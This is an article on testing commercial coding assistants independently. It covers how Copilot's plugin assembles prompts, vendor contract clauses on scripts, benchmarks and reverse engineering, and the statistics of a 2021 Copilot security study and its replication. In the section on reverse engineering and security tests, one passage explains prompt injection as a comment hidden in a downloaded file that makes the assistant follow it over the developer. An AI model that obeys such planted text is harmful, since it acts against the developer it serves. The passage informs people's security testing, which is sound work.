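# Independent evaluation of commercial coding assistants under limits on automated access

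## How a plugin-based coding assistant works and why it is hard to test

A coding assistant, such as GitHub Copilot, TabNine or Cursor, is a commercial product that writes or edits code for a software developer. Early assistants were plugins, which run inside the developer's code editor, send part of the developer's text to the vendor's servers and display the reply. Code that the assistant proposes at the cursor is called a completion. Researchers and customers have reason to check completions independently of the vendor, because the code may be wrong, insecure or copied from another project. A thorough check requires thousands of completions produced under known conditions, but vendors built these products for one person typing at a keyboard.

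### From TabNine to agents

Jacob Jackson, a computer science student at the University of Waterloo, created TabNine in 2018. A stronger version, Deep TabNine, followed in 2019 but needed more computing power than ordinary laptops had. The technology news site Synced (2019) reported that it required more than 10 billion floating-point operations per second, so its developers offered a cloud server to run it. When a model runs on the vendor's server, testers outside the company cannot copy, freeze or inspect it.

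GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, ran Copilot on remote servers from the start. GitHub (2021) announced the technical preview on 29 June 2021, with completions from Codex, a family of OpenAI models trained on public code. GitHub released Copilot to the public a year later at $10 a month, with plugins for four editors or editor families (Visual Studio Magazine, *GitHub Copilot 'AI Pair Programmer' Now Generally Available at $10/Month*, 2022). Cursor, released in 2023 and renamed Grok Build in November 2026, is instead a whole editor built on the code of VS Code, Microsoft's free editor.

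Agents came next, taking an instruction in plain English, then reading files, editing several of them and running commands until the task was finished. Microsoft wrote on the editor's blog that "Agents took over VS Code in 2025". But GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes completion as still the most widely used Copilot feature, and most of the difficulties of testing show up in it first.

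### The path of one completion

Parth Thakkar, a programmer, took apart version 1.57 of Copilot's plugin and published his findings. For a long time, these were outsiders' main source on what the plugin does when a developer types the first line of a function and pauses. In November 2025 the VS Code team open-sourced this part of the plugin, as it announced in *Open Source AI Editor* (2025). Testers can now read the part of Copilot that runs on the developer's machine, but they still cannot see what happens on GitHub's servers.

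The pause may not trigger a request. According to VS Code, the plugin first checks whether the developer is typing out a suggestion already on screen, then whether a stored suggestion fits, then whether an earlier request is still streaming back. It builds a new prompt only if all three checks fail. Thakkar, in *Copilot Internals*, found another filter in version 1.57. It used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to turn eleven features of the situation into a score between 0 and 1, and the plugin sent nothing if the score was below 0.15. A closing parenthesis as the last character had a weight of −0.999 and an opening one +0.932, so replacing one with the other changed the odds about sevenfold. The features also included whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion and how long ago. Two testers with identical files could therefore get different results, one a completion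 and the other nothing, and the tester who got nothing could not tell whether the model had returned an empty answer or the plugin had never sent a request. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) imitated this filter as the baseline for their own in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*.

If a request does go out, the plugin has to choose which parts of the developer's files to send, a step called context assembly. The limits were tight in the early years. GitHub (2023) gave about 6,000 characters as the most that a sufficiently fast model could take in. The plugin sent text from before and after the cursor, along with snippets from other files open in the editor. Thakkar worked out that the plugin found these snippets by taking open files in the same programming language, cutting each into overlapping windows of 60 lines, and comparing every window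 with the current file. It compared them using Jaccard similarity, J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is the number of distinct items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If a window has 40 distinct words, the current file has 60, and 20 are common to both, the similarity is 20/80, or 0.25. The best window from each file became a candidate for the prompt.

Much of the prompt can come from this step. In Thakkar's example, 2,196 of the prompt's 3,142 characters before the cursor position came from a second file. A tester who opens one short file in an empty project is therefore testing the product under conditions that few working developers encounter. The plugin's behavior could also differ between users of the same version, because GitHub controlled several settings, including the window size, through A/B tests, in which different users get different variants.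 Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) had none of this information for *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, an early security study of Copilot, because GitHub's documentation did not describe which lines the plugin uploaded.

The plugin sends the assembled prompt to a server that sits between it and the model. David Cheney, who led GitHub's work on that server, described it in a talk in November 2024. QCon's *Speaker* page for the talk lists hundreds of millions of requests a day and an average response time under 200 milliseconds. ZenML's *Building a Low-Latency Global Code Completion Service*, a summary of the talk, adds that developers cancel 45 to 50 percent of requests by continuing to type before the answer arrives. GitHub can also alter requests on the server. When a new model began to emit a stray end-of-file marker, the team had the server add an instruction to each request discouraging it.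 The server can also split traffic between models and run A/B tests without sending the plugin any sign of it. So even a tester who records everything the laptop sends does not know exactly what the model received.

The tester also can't directly see which model is running or what its settings are. Thakkar had to modify the plugin's logging to learn that the model was named "cushman-ml". From that name he inferred a size of 12 billion parameters, where others might have assumed 175 billion. Developers can now choose a model from a menu, but it offers only the models on GitHub's list, which GitHub warns may contain a single entry. An empty field in the settings shows only that the default model is running.

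The most important setting is temperature, which controls how random the output is. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a score z, and picks token i with a probability proportional to exp(z_i / T), where T is the temperature. If there are two candidate tokens with scores 2 and 1, and the second leads to a security flaw, the model picks the second 27% of the time at T = 1 and less than 1% of the time at T = 0.2. Any measured rate of flawed code therefore depends on the temperature. Pearce and colleagues found that users could override Copilot's temperature but could not see its default value. The researchers kept the default because they wanted to study what ordinary developers got.

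The model may write several candidate completions, and filters then remove some. In the pipeline that GitHub published in 2023, the model generates n completions and the editor shows n or fewer. Thakkar found checks that discarded repetitive text and anything the developer had already typed. GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions lists filters for offensive content and insecure code, plus one that blocks or labels matches with public code, depending on the user's settings. A security tester sees only the completions that pass these filters, so a low rate of flaws could mean that the model writes safe code or that a filter catches its unsafe code.

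The suggestions a developer sees also depend on how the developer asked for them. Version 1.57 requested one to three candidates for grey text at the cursor. It requested ten for a separate panel, which the developer opens deliberately, and skipped the score that could block a request. The panel appeals to researchers because it yields more samples per keystroke. Pearce and colleagues used a list of this kind, with up to 25 options ranked by a confidence score whose formal definition they did not have. But most developers either accept the grey text or ignore it, so results from the panel apply to them only if the two routes produce similar code.

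### Testing a model and testing a product

Researchers use "black-box access" to mean being able to send inputs and see outputs without seeing the model, its settings or its training data. A plugin gives a tester black-box access to the product but not to the model, because the tester controls the files and the cursor while the plugin and the server compose the model's actual input. Testing the model this way requires a model API, a programming interface through which a script sends an exact prompt and gets the reply with no coding assistant in between.

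Many researchers test a proxy model, which they believe is the same as, or similar to, the model in the product. This is reasonable because if a model tends to write database queries that an attacker can exploit, the plugin is unlikely to correct this. An API also lets the tester specify the model version and often fix the settings. However, the product's other parts do affect results. The best evidence comes from a vendor, GitHub, which reported that adding snippets from neighbouring files to the prompt raised developers' acceptance of suggestions by 5% in relative terms, and that adding the text after the cursor raised it by 10%.

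The difference between a public model and the product has probably grown since Codex. GitHub reports that general chat models do poorly at filling in code in the middle of a file because they insert it in the wrong place, repeat what comes before the cursor or overwrite what comes after it. GitHub therefore trained its own completion model. It also trained one for next edit suggestions, which predict where the developer will make the next change, because the large models it tried were too slow and the small ones too weak. GitHub's engineers write that this model works only because they designed it together with the prompt and the editor's display. Testing a general-purpose model through an API therefore gives weak evidence about such a product, though it gives good evidence about the model itself, which is enough for some questions.

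A test of the whole product, by contrast, measures what developers receive but doesn't show why a completion is bad. The cause may be the model, a snippet from a neighbouring file or a filter that removed a better candidate. Users also lack this information, and one of the 17 developers interviewed for *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) asked for "an end-to-end transparent diagram" of what the tool does.

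### Why a benchmark needs a script

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Suppose it has 500 programming tasks, and the tester wants ten completions of each because the same prompt can produce different code each time. If a person needs 30 seconds to open the file, place the cursor, wait and save the result, these 5,000 requests will take almost 42 hours for one product in one configuration. A script could make the requests unattended and repeat them after the next update.

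Smaller samples give less precise estimates. If 30% of completions contain some flaw, an estimate from 25 independent completions has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 25), or about nine percentage points. With 5,000 independent completions, the error falls below one point, though it is somewhat larger in practice because ten answers to one task resemble each other. Pearce and colleagues noted that a person had to request the results in their own study, which limited their sample size.

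GitHub runs such scripts itself. *The road to better completions*, a post by its engineers, describes a benchmark that simulates tasks in internal and public code, accepts the suggestions, and counts how often the result builds and passes its tests. The post also reports better scores than a small OpenAI model on a public benchmark for filling gaps in code. That model is called GPT-4.1-mini in the text but GPT-4o-mini in the chart description, a discrepancy that an independent rerun would normally clear up.

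### Four separate obstacles

Complaints about closed access tend to conflate four problems: the lack of a programming interface, rate limits, contract terms, and hidden or changing versions. The following sections cover them separately because they have different remedies.

Copilot's preview gave researchers no practical way to request completions from a script. This is an engineering obstacle, and a vendor can remove it by publishing a programming interface or a headless mode, which is a supported way to run the assistant without an editor window. Without either, a tester can write a script that simulates a person's keystrokes. Progress has been uneven across features. Customers can now send Copilot's chat and agent traffic through their own servers, but inline completions always run on GitHub's infrastructure, according to Kong's *GitHub Copilot BYOK Custom Endpoint*, a guide from a company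 that sells such servers.

Rate limits cap how many requests an account may make in a given time, whether a person or a script makes them. Pearce and colleagues ran into them while working by hand. Testers can wait, but this lengthens the test, and the product may change before it ends. According to GitHub's documentation on *auto model selection*, users who let Copilot pick the model face less rate limiting, but a tester who does so no longer controls which model is being tested.

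Contract terms are a legal obstacle to testing, separate from the technical ones. An automated-access clause forbids or limits the use of a service by bots and scripts. A benchmark clause forbids the publication of test results or sets conditions on it. A test script may work even if running it or publishing its results breaches the contract, and a vendor may permit automated testing without providing an interface for it.

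Even without the other three obstacles, testers would still face hidden and changing versions. A change in behaviour caused by the vendor's updates is called drift, and GitHub's own figures show how large it can be. The company trains dozens of candidate models a month for next edit suggestions and tries the best ones on a small share of live requests. It replaced the model three times in the feature's first year. The November release showed suggestions 24.5% less often than the model it replaced, and developers' acceptance rate was 26.5% higher.

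Chat and agents also change quickly, though users can see more there. GitHub's list of supported models records 18 retirements between October 2025 and May 2026. When automatic selection is on, Copilot chooses a model based on the type of task and how busy each model is, according to GitHub's *Getting more from each token*, and the company plans to make this the only option on its Free and Student plans. Users can hover over a reply to see which model answered, according to GitHub's *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code* (2026). This lets a tester label results afterwards, but not hold the model constant during a test. Pearce and colleagues had no version number to report, and they archived every completion they received. Others can use that archive to check their analysis, but cannot collect the same data again.

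## What the vendors' terms forbid

A developer who installs a coding assistant accepts a contract with the vendor, usually made up of several documents. Individual Copilot users accept GitHub's *Terms of Service*, whose current version took effect on 27 April 2026, and its *Acceptable Use Policies*, which list forbidden conduct. Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise licences have separate product terms under GitHub's *Terms for Additional Products and Features* (2026). Two researchers testing the same product may therefore have to follow different rules if one has a personal subscription and the other a university licence.

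Cursor's contracts name its creator, Anysphere, as the vendor. SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere on 14 August 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Cursor更名Grok Build* (凤凰网, 2026). *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the product kept the software that runs Cursor's agents when it became Grok Build. On 4 December, a banner above Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, the contract for business customers, showed the new name, but the contract was still with Anysphere. Individual users accept Anysphere's *Terms of Service*. Both groups must also follow Anysphere's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which overrides the contracts in any conflict over acceptable use.

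Vendors change their terms as well as their products. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Cursor introduced its list of use restrictions in June 2025, including bans on reverse engineering, resale, data scraping and training competing models. *Change record* (ConductAtlas, 2026), from a service that tracks contracts automatically, reports that Cursor's terms replaced arbitration with lawsuits in Texas, under Texas law, on 14 August 2026, the day the SpaceX purchase closed. Anysphere's changes take effect as soon as the company posts them, whereas GitHub promises 30 days' notice of material ones. A researcher whose test runs for several months should save the terms along with the results.

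Two other vendors' contracts are useful for comparison. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026) cover Devin, a coding agent, and Windsurf, a code editor. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover the company's products for individuals. The vendors' terms differ most on the use of scripts and on publishing results.

| Vendor | Scripts and bots | Publishing test results | Date of terms |
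|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (Copilot, individual plans) | No general ban, but no "excessive automated bulk activity" | No general ban | April 2026 |
| Anysphere (Cursor, now Grok Build) | Banned | Allowed with everything needed to replicate the test | Copies from August and December 2026 |
| Cognition (enterprise customers) | Not among the main restrictions | Banned | January 2026 |
| Anthropic (individual users) | Banned without an API key or explicit permission | No ban among the listed restrictions | October 2025 |
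| Tabnine | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | |

### Automated access

Automated-access clauses mostly affect interface automation, in which a script operates the editor with keystrokes and cursor movements. Anthropic forbids individual users from accessing its services "through automated or non-human means, whether through a bot, script, or otherwise", unless it has explicitly permitted this or they use an API key, a credential that lets a program use the model API. Separate commercial terms cover use with a key. A researcher can therefore send thousands of prompts through the API, but needs Anthropic's permission to run a script on the consumer product.

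Anysphere uses the same wording for Cursor without either exception. It puts the ban at the end of a list about breaking laws and regulations, where readers looking for rules on scripts could easily miss it. The ban as written is probably wider than Anysphere intended, because the company defines its service to include its own APIs, which exist for programs to use. Anysphere may mean to forbid only scripts it has not approved, but the policy doesn't include that limit, so a careful tester would ask for written permission.

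Even a script that only saves completions to a file could violate a vendor's terms, though a person requests each one by hand. Anysphere's policy forbids "scraping, harvesting or reselling" suggestions, although its terms for individual users give them whatever rights the company has in those suggestions. Users may surely copy their own results by hand, but it is less clear whether they may use a program to do it.

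GitHub does not ban scripts outright. Its main terms allow machine accounts, which a person sets up, takes responsibility for, and uses "exclusively for performing automated tasks". This rule covers GitHub as a whole and does not mention Copilot, so it does not clearly permit a script that requests Copilot completions. But the rule makes it hard to argue that automation alone breaches the contract.

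GitHub's acceptable use policies from September 2021, the year Copilot's preview began, contained no flat ban on scripts either. Its *Terms for Additional Products and Features* (2021), dated 10 August, had no section on Copilot at all. GitHub may have set further conditions for preview users in a separate agreement. But as far as the public terms show, the main obstacle to early testers using scripts was that Copilot had no programming interface.

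It is unclear whether Tabnine forbids automated access. In May 2026, ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Policy and Prohibited Conduct* reported that Tabnine's terms ban it without the company's prior written consent. But ConductAtlas produces such records by machine, and its September record of the same contract, *Tabnine Terms of Use*, carries a notice that ConductAtlas has withheld clauses it had previously published. The reported ban may be one of those clauses, so the May record is weak evidence of what Tabnine forbids. The September record also quotes a passage under which anyone who downloads and installs the product accepts the terms, so a tester should read them before installing it.

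### Bulk use and rate limits

A vendor that tolerates scripts may still object to the number of requests. In 2021 GitHub forbade "any form of excessive automated bulk activity", giving spamming and cryptocurrency mining as examples. By 2026 GitHub had moved the phrase into a longer list that includes phishing, fake accounts and automated starring, which makes a project look more popular than it is. A benchmark has little in common with any of these. A test of 5,000 completions would also add less than 0.005% to one day's traffic on Copilot's completion server.

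GitHub does not define "excessive", and it can respond to a violation however it chooses, including by closing the account. Both versions of the policy also forbid users to "exploit any portion of the Service" without written permission. The same sentence also lists copy, sell and resell, which suggests that GitHub mainly had commercial resale in mind. A university lawyer might still want GitHub to confirm this before a large test.

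GitHub allows each person only one free personal account and one free machine account, and several people may not share a login. These rules limit how far evaluators can spread work over more accounts to get around the rate limits that slowed Pearce and colleagues. Anysphere's policy forbids getting around rate limits by any method. A team can reasonably divide a test among members who each have their own subscription, but conditions are then harder to keep the same because the vendor may give different accounts different settings.

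Researchers who study public code face other limits, since they often download large numbers of projects through GitHub's general-purpose API. GitHub may suspend API access for "abuse or excessively frequent requests", and it alone decides what counts as excessive. It promises to make a reasonable attempt to warn the user by email first. Researchers may not pool access tokens to exceed the limits, but GitHub may sell subscriptions for heavier use. It can also slow or suspend accounts that use far more bandwidth than others using similar features.

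GitHub also restricts the use of its own computers for testing. GitHub Actions runs scripts for software projects, and jobs that run on GitHub's machines must relate to producing, testing, deploying or publishing the project in the repository where they run. A benchmark might qualify if it is itself that project, but running the test on the researcher's own machine avoids this question.

### Publishing test results

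Benchmark clauses began with databases. According to Dyck's *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (2002), David DeWitt was an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin in Madison in 1982, where he developed one of the first parallel database systems. His team also wrote the Wisconsin Benchmark, ran it on several databases and published the results. Cube's *DeWitt Clause or can you benchmark a database* recounts that Michael Stonebraker, co-creator of the Ingres database, called DeWitt to complain. Oracle, whose database had performed poorly, wanted DeWitt fired, according to Brent Ozar's *The DeWitt Clause*, and changed its licence so that nobody could publish benchmarks without its approval.

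Most database vendors eventually adopted similar terms, which became known as DeWitt clauses. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for database benchmarking* (2021) cites them as a main reason published comparisons often omit the systems' names. Researchers can still learn from such a comparison that one design is faster than another, but customers can't use it to decide which product to buy.

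Some vendors have since given up the clause. Databricks dropped it in November 2021, and Snowflake changed its acceptable use policy similarly. SingleStore announced the same step in *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Greater Transparency in Benchmarking* and invited people to test its database. These companies compete with older vendors such as Oracle, so they probably expected to benefit from open comparison. But Dicken writes in *Transparency in benchmarking* that many cloud vendors still restrict comparative tests. He also acknowledges that no benchmark can predict a database's exact performance for a particular customer, because workloads and configurations differ. Vendors can reasonably worry about misleading tests, but a ban on publication also suppresses careful ones.

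Cognition has applied this kind of ban to coding assistants. Its enterprise customers may not "publicly publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services". Besides benchmark scores, "performance information" could cover a count of insecure completions from a manual test or the time developers took in an experiment. In the same list, Cognition provides for written exceptions to its bans on competing products and model training, but not to this one, whereas Oracle's clause allowed for approval. The word "publicly" seems to allow private sharing, but customers may use the products only for "internal business purposes", which may not include academic research.

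Anysphere's terms are milder. Customers may not give benchmark results to any third party unless they "include all necessary information for others to replicate the tests". The same wording applies to individuals and businesses. This condition resembles ordinary scientific practice, and it addresses the worry about misleading tests without giving the vendor a veto. It also applies earlier than Cognition's ban, because a journal's reviewer is a third party even before publication. A researcher therefore needs to have the full replication material ready before sending a draft to anyone outside the team.

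Full replication may be impossible, however. A tester can publish the tasks, files, settings, dates and raw completions, but not a server-side prompt or model version that the vendor keeps hidden. The clause presumably covers only what the tester knows, since it would be absurd to demand information that only Anysphere has. Nobody can repeat a test of Cursor, either, once it stops offering the model tested. OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November 2026 as the shutoff date.

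Anysphere lets researchers publish benchmarks, but its ban on scripts makes that permission even less useful. Without a special exception, both the original tester and anyone replicating the test would have to request every completion by hand, which makes a large benchmark very laborious to produce.

GitHub's public terms of 2021 and 2026 contain no general ban on publishing test results. By 2026 GitHub had added a "Competitive Benchmarking" clause. A company that uses a GitHub product while offering a competing one must waive, for GitHub, any restrictions on benchmark testing in its own terms. If Cognition used Copilot, for example, GitHub could test Devin despite Cognition's ban. The waiver does not extend to independent researchers.

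Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a similar clause by January 2020. In the passage quoted by the database blog Small Datum (2020), the other party agreed that AWS could test that party's products and disclose the results, even if that party's own terms restricted this. The blogger wondered whether the effect would resemble copyleft, under which people who distribute modified free software must share it on the same terms. Such clauses may discourage vendors from restricting benchmarks, but they help large companies with many business customers more than they help universities.

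GitHub allows people to use public, non-personal information from its site for research "only if any publications resulting from that research are open access". This rule has not changed since at least 2021. It applies whether researchers scrape the information or collect it through the API, so it affects studies of code and reviews in public repositories. The policy does not define "open access", so it is unclear whether a free preprint is enough when the final article is behind a paywall. The limit to non-personal information also matters, because a code project's history usually includes contributors' names and email addresses. GitHub requires anyone who collects personal information to follow its privacy statement and to use the data only for purposes the person has authorised.

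All four vendors with dated terms in the table tell users to check what the product generates. GitHub, for instance, makes users responsible for "reviewing, testing, and validating any Output before use". Cognition's customers have the same duty but may not publish what they learn about performance, so each new customer has to repeat work that others have done.

### Reverse engineering and security tests

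Parth Thakkar reverse engineered the Copilot plugin and learned how the assistant chose its context. Doing the same to Cursor would breach Anysphere's terms, which forbid users to reverse engineer the service or try to discover its "underlying structure". That phrase might also cover intercepting the editor's traffic to see what it sends. Cognition and Anthropic also ban reverse engineering. Anysphere and Anthropic make exceptions where the law prohibits such a ban, so the same study could be permitted in one country and a breach in another.

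GitHub's main terms contain no general ban on reverse engineering, but they forbid copying or reusing the service's JavaScript without permission. This could affect anyone who publishes long extracts from a plugin. The problem is smaller for Copilot now that its plugin's completion code is open source.

Anysphere also forbids "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection". Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, such as a comment in a downloaded file, so that the assistant follows them instead of the developer's. Researchers have to attempt this attack to test whether Cursor resists it. They don't have to attempt it to request ordinary code and check it for security flaws, so the clause affects research on attacks against the assistant much more than research on the quality of its code. Anysphere also requires its official written consent before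 anyone circumvents safeguards. When Cursor uses another company's model, that company's policies also apply, so a researcher might need permission from both companies.

GitHub forbids attempts to gain unauthorised access to any service, device or account, but exempts activities that a bug bounty programme permits. Under such a programme, an organisation invites outsiders to look for security flaws and usually pays for valid reports. The exemption can cover security tests, but only of the organisation that authorised them.

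### Building competing products

Bans on building competing products can affect researchers who train models, though they seem aimed at rival companies. A team might, for example, collect 10,000 completions and use them to train a small classifier that recognises insecure code. Cognition forbids using output to train artificial intelligence models without its written approval, whether or not the model would compete with its products. Anysphere's individual and business terms forbid such training only if the model competes with its service. Its acceptable use policy also forbids training models that compete with the companies that supply Cursor's models. The classifier probably wouldn't compete with Anysphere or its suppliers, but an open-source code model might.

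Anthropic's wording is harder to interpret. It bars individual users from developing competing products or services, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms". This could mean only models that compete with Anthropic's, or it could mean that all model training counts as competition. GitHub's main terms have no comparable ban on using Copilot's output, and GitHub doesn't claim to own that output.

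Other researchers need the raw completions to check a study, but a company could use a published archive of them to train a competing model. Anysphere forbids customers to "knowingly permit any third party" to do what they may not do themselves. A researcher might reduce this risk by releasing the archive under a licence that forbids such training. The ban on harvesting suggestions would still apply, and it is hard to reconcile with Anysphere's requirement that testers publish enough for others to replicate their work.

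### Confidential previews

Vendors often let selected users try a preview of a product before its public release, when an independent test could still influence the design. GitHub treats the non-public information it gives these users as confidential, and they may use it only to test and evaluate the preview. This clearly covers a private description of a planned feature, but it is less clear whether code that the preview generates counts as information from GitHub. The duty of confidentiality ends for anything that becomes public without a breach, including when GitHub turns a private preview into a public one. The clause may therefore delay a study's publication rather than prevent it. But GitHub can change a preview at any time without notice, so by then the results may describe a version that no longer exists.

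Anysphere's business agreement is narrower, since beta features are confidential only if the company marks them as confidential or tells the customer they are. Its individual terms don't include this provision, though beta features may come with additional terms. Cognition defines confidential information more broadly, as anything about its business or products that the recipient would reasonably consider confidential, even if unlabeled. The duty of confidentiality generally lasts until five years after the agreement ends, longer than many versions of a coding assistant remain available.

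## Tests carried out by hand

The simplest way to test a coding assistant is to use it by hand. This needs no programming interface and avoids the bans on scripts in contracts like Anysphere's. But it is slow, so the samples are small, and it is hard to judge what conclusions they can support.

### The 2021 security study

Pearce and colleagues tested Copilot in August 2021, during its technical preview, to find out how often it proposed insecure code and what in the file made that more likely. They started with the US non-profit MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. They left out seven, mostly because a short piece of code is not enough to judge them, and wrote three scenarios for each of the other 18.

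A scenario is a short unfinished program that a careless programmer might complete in a way that introduces the weakness being tested. One, written in C, creates three random numbers and ends with a comment about converting them to text. Copilot's top completion reserved 32 characters for each number. A number of this type can need 48, so the program could write past the reserved space into neighbouring memory, which attackers can sometimes exploit to run their own code.

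The researchers wrote the scenarios and requested the completions by hand, "due to the restricted usage patterns of Copilot". They asked for up to 25 completions per scenario. Python scripts then inserted each completion into its scenario, made simple repairs such as adding a missing brace, and ran CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding flaws in code. CodeQL could not assess everything, so the researchers themselves judged the programs in 32 of the 89 scenarios, including all 18 in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Automating the requests would therefore have removed only part of the manual work.

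Twenty-five completions for each scenario would have given the team 2,225 programs, but Copilot often returned fewer distinct options and some did not compile, which left 1,689. About 40% of these were vulnerable. Copilot's top-ranked option, which novices may be the most likely to accept, was vulnerable in 39% of scenarios.

| Part of the study | Scenarios | Valid programs | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
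| 18 common weaknesses, in C and Python | 54 | 1,084 | 44% |
| Variations on one database task, in Python | 17 | 407 | 37% |
| Six hardware weaknesses, in Verilog | 18 | 198 | 28% |

The researchers behind the well-known 40% figure chose situations in which a flaw was likely, so it does not measure how much of the code Copilot wrote for working developers was insecure. Different situations would have produced a different number. The rate also varied by type of flaw within the study. It was 19% for cross-site scripting, in which a web page displays a visitor's input without making it safe, and 60% for path traversal, in which a user reaches files outside the intended folder.

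Other decisions lowered the figure. The researchers checked each program only for the weakness its scenario was about. They counted a program as safe if Copilot had built a dangerous database query but stopped before using it. They did not check whether programs worked, so a useless one could be counted as safe.

Removing duplicates could have raised or lowered the figure. If the model writes the same safe program 20 times out of 25, and five different unsafe ones once each, a developer has a 20% chance of getting unsafe code, but five of the six distinct programs, or 83%, are unsafe. The study measured something closer to the share of distinct programs that are unsafe.

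The study's database results have remained more useful than its headline figure because they compare Copilot's output across versions of the same file. The researchers took one task, removing an email address from a list of subscriptions, and changed one detail of the file at a time. In the original version, 6 of 25 programs were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. When the file already contained another database function, none of 18 programs was vulnerable if that function was secure, and 17 of 18 were if it was insecure. Copilot seems to have followed the style of the existing code, so a test in an empty file may reveal little about how it behaves in a well-kept or badly kept project.

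### How precise the numbers are

Pearce and colleagues warned that manual requests and rate limits might have left them with too few samples per scenario for statistical conclusions.

The usual 95% margin of error for a share p, measured on n independent items, is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a scenario with 25 completions and a rate of 40%, this is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/25), or about ±19 percentage points. With 25 completions per scenario, a tester can't reliably tell a scenario that goes wrong a quarter of the time from one that goes wrong half the time.

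Some of the study's results may be due to chance. The researchers tried naming an author at the top of the database file. With the lead author of a very popular Python library, 4 of 25 programs were vulnerable, and with Hammond Pearce, the study's own lead author, 11 of 24 were. The rate with Pearce's name is 22 percentage points above the original version's 6 of 25, but the margin on that difference is about ±26 points, so his name may not have made the code less secure. None of 18 programs were vulnerable when a neighbouring function was secure, compared with 17 of 18 when it was insecure, a difference far too large to be chance.

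For the study as a whole, the same formula with n = 1,689 gives a margin of only ±2.3 points. But the formula treats every program as independent, and programs from the same scenario resemble each other. In one scenario all 24 programs were vulnerable, and in another none of the 18 were. After checking a few programs from a scenario like these, a tester learns little from the rest.

Statisticians correct for this by working out how many independent items the sample is worth:

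n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of completions per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between completions of the same scenario. If ρ is 0, they are no more alike than completions of different scenarios, and if it is 1, they all have the same result. The study has about 19 programs per scenario (1,689/89). With an assumed ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 18 × 0.5 = 10, so the 1,689 programs are equivalent to about 169 independent ones and the margin grows to ±7.4 points. The counts that Pearce and colleagues published suggest a correlation nearer 0.3, which would make the margin about ±6. Even this is somewhat too narrow, because 17 of the scenarios are versions of the same task.

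The formula also shows where more work would pay off. The following margins all assume a rate of 40% and a correlation of 0.5.

| Design | Programs | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 89 scenarios, 19 completions each | about 1,690 | ±7.4 |
| 89 scenarios, 38 completions each | about 3,380 | ±7.3 |
| 178 scenarios, 19 completions each | about 3,380 | ±5.2 |
| 338 scenarios, 5 completions each | 1,690 | ±4.0 |

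Doubling the completions per scenario barely narrows the margin. Even unlimited completions would leave it at ±7.2, because the uncertainty comes from having only 89 scenarios. Doubling the scenarios narrows the margin much more, and spreading the original number of programs over 338 scenarios narrows it further still.

To estimate the overall rate, a tester with a week to spend should usually write more scenarios and request fewer completions of each. Hand testers have a practical reason to do the opposite, because a new scenario takes thought to write, while extra completions from Copilot's panel take almost no effort to request. Those completions still take effort to judge wherever CodeQL can't judge them. For a question about one particular prompt, such as whether an author's name matters, the tester should request more completions of that prompt, since only they can answer it.

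The margins above assume that the 89 scenarios are a random sample from a larger set. No formula accounts for how the scenarios were chosen, because nobody has a list of all the situations in which a developer might ask Copilot for risky code.

### The replication

Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, tested a newer version of Copilot on the 29 Python scenarios from the 2021 study. They used version 1.77.9225 but did not know which version the first team had used.

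Copilot had become more awkward to test by hand. The researchers tried values from 10 to 100 for ListCount, the setting for the maximum number of suggestions in the panel, and got an unpredictable number every time. They requested suggestions repeatedly and collected up to 55 per scenario. Another setting should have displayed Copilot's confidence scores, which Pearce and colleagues had reported for every option, but no scores appeared. After the team removed duplicates and programs with syntax errors, 411 programs remained, with 32 in one scenario and one in another.

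Of the 411 programs, 112 (27.25%) were vulnerable. Majdinasab and colleagues compare this with 36.54% in the original study, but that baseline is slightly too low because their table lists one vulnerable program in a scenario where the 2021 table lists 11. The original figure for Python was 38.35% (219 of 571), so the rate fell by about 11 percentage points. It fell in 19 scenarios, rose in nine and stayed at zero in one.

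According to Majdinasab and colleagues, GitHub announced a system in February 2023 to block common insecure patterns, including hard-coded passwords, SQL injection and path injection. This gave reason to expect fewer vulnerable programs in the replication. In the three scenarios about hard-coded credentials, 23 of 65 programs were vulnerable in 2021 and none of 47 in the replication. For SQL injection, vulnerable programs fell from 8 of 12 to none of 16 in one scenario but rose from 12 of 25 to 19 of 27 in another.

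However, the way of measuring had also changed. The CodeQL queries that Pearce and colleagues had written for hard-coded credentials and one of the path scenarios no longer worked with the newer CodeQL, so Majdinasab and colleagues used others. The two teams also judged password storage differently. Programs should hash passwords before storing them, which turns them into codes that are hard to reverse. Pearce and colleagues counted weak hashing methods as a flaw, but Majdinasab and colleagues did not consider the strength of the hashing.

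These differences affect seven scenarios, which contain 70 of the 219 vulnerable programs from 2021 but only three of the 112 from the replication. Without those scenarios, the vulnerable share is almost the same in both studies, at 34.0% (149 of 438) in 2021 and 34.9% (109 of 312) in the replication. If each of the 22 remaining scenarios counts equally, the share instead falls from 36% to 27%, but with so few scenarios the margin of error on that change is about ±14 points.

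The two headline percentages make the replication look like stronger evidence of a safer Copilot than it is, but the replication isn't evidence against an improvement either. GitHub had set out to block hard-coded credentials, among other patterns, so leaving those scenarios out may hide a real improvement.

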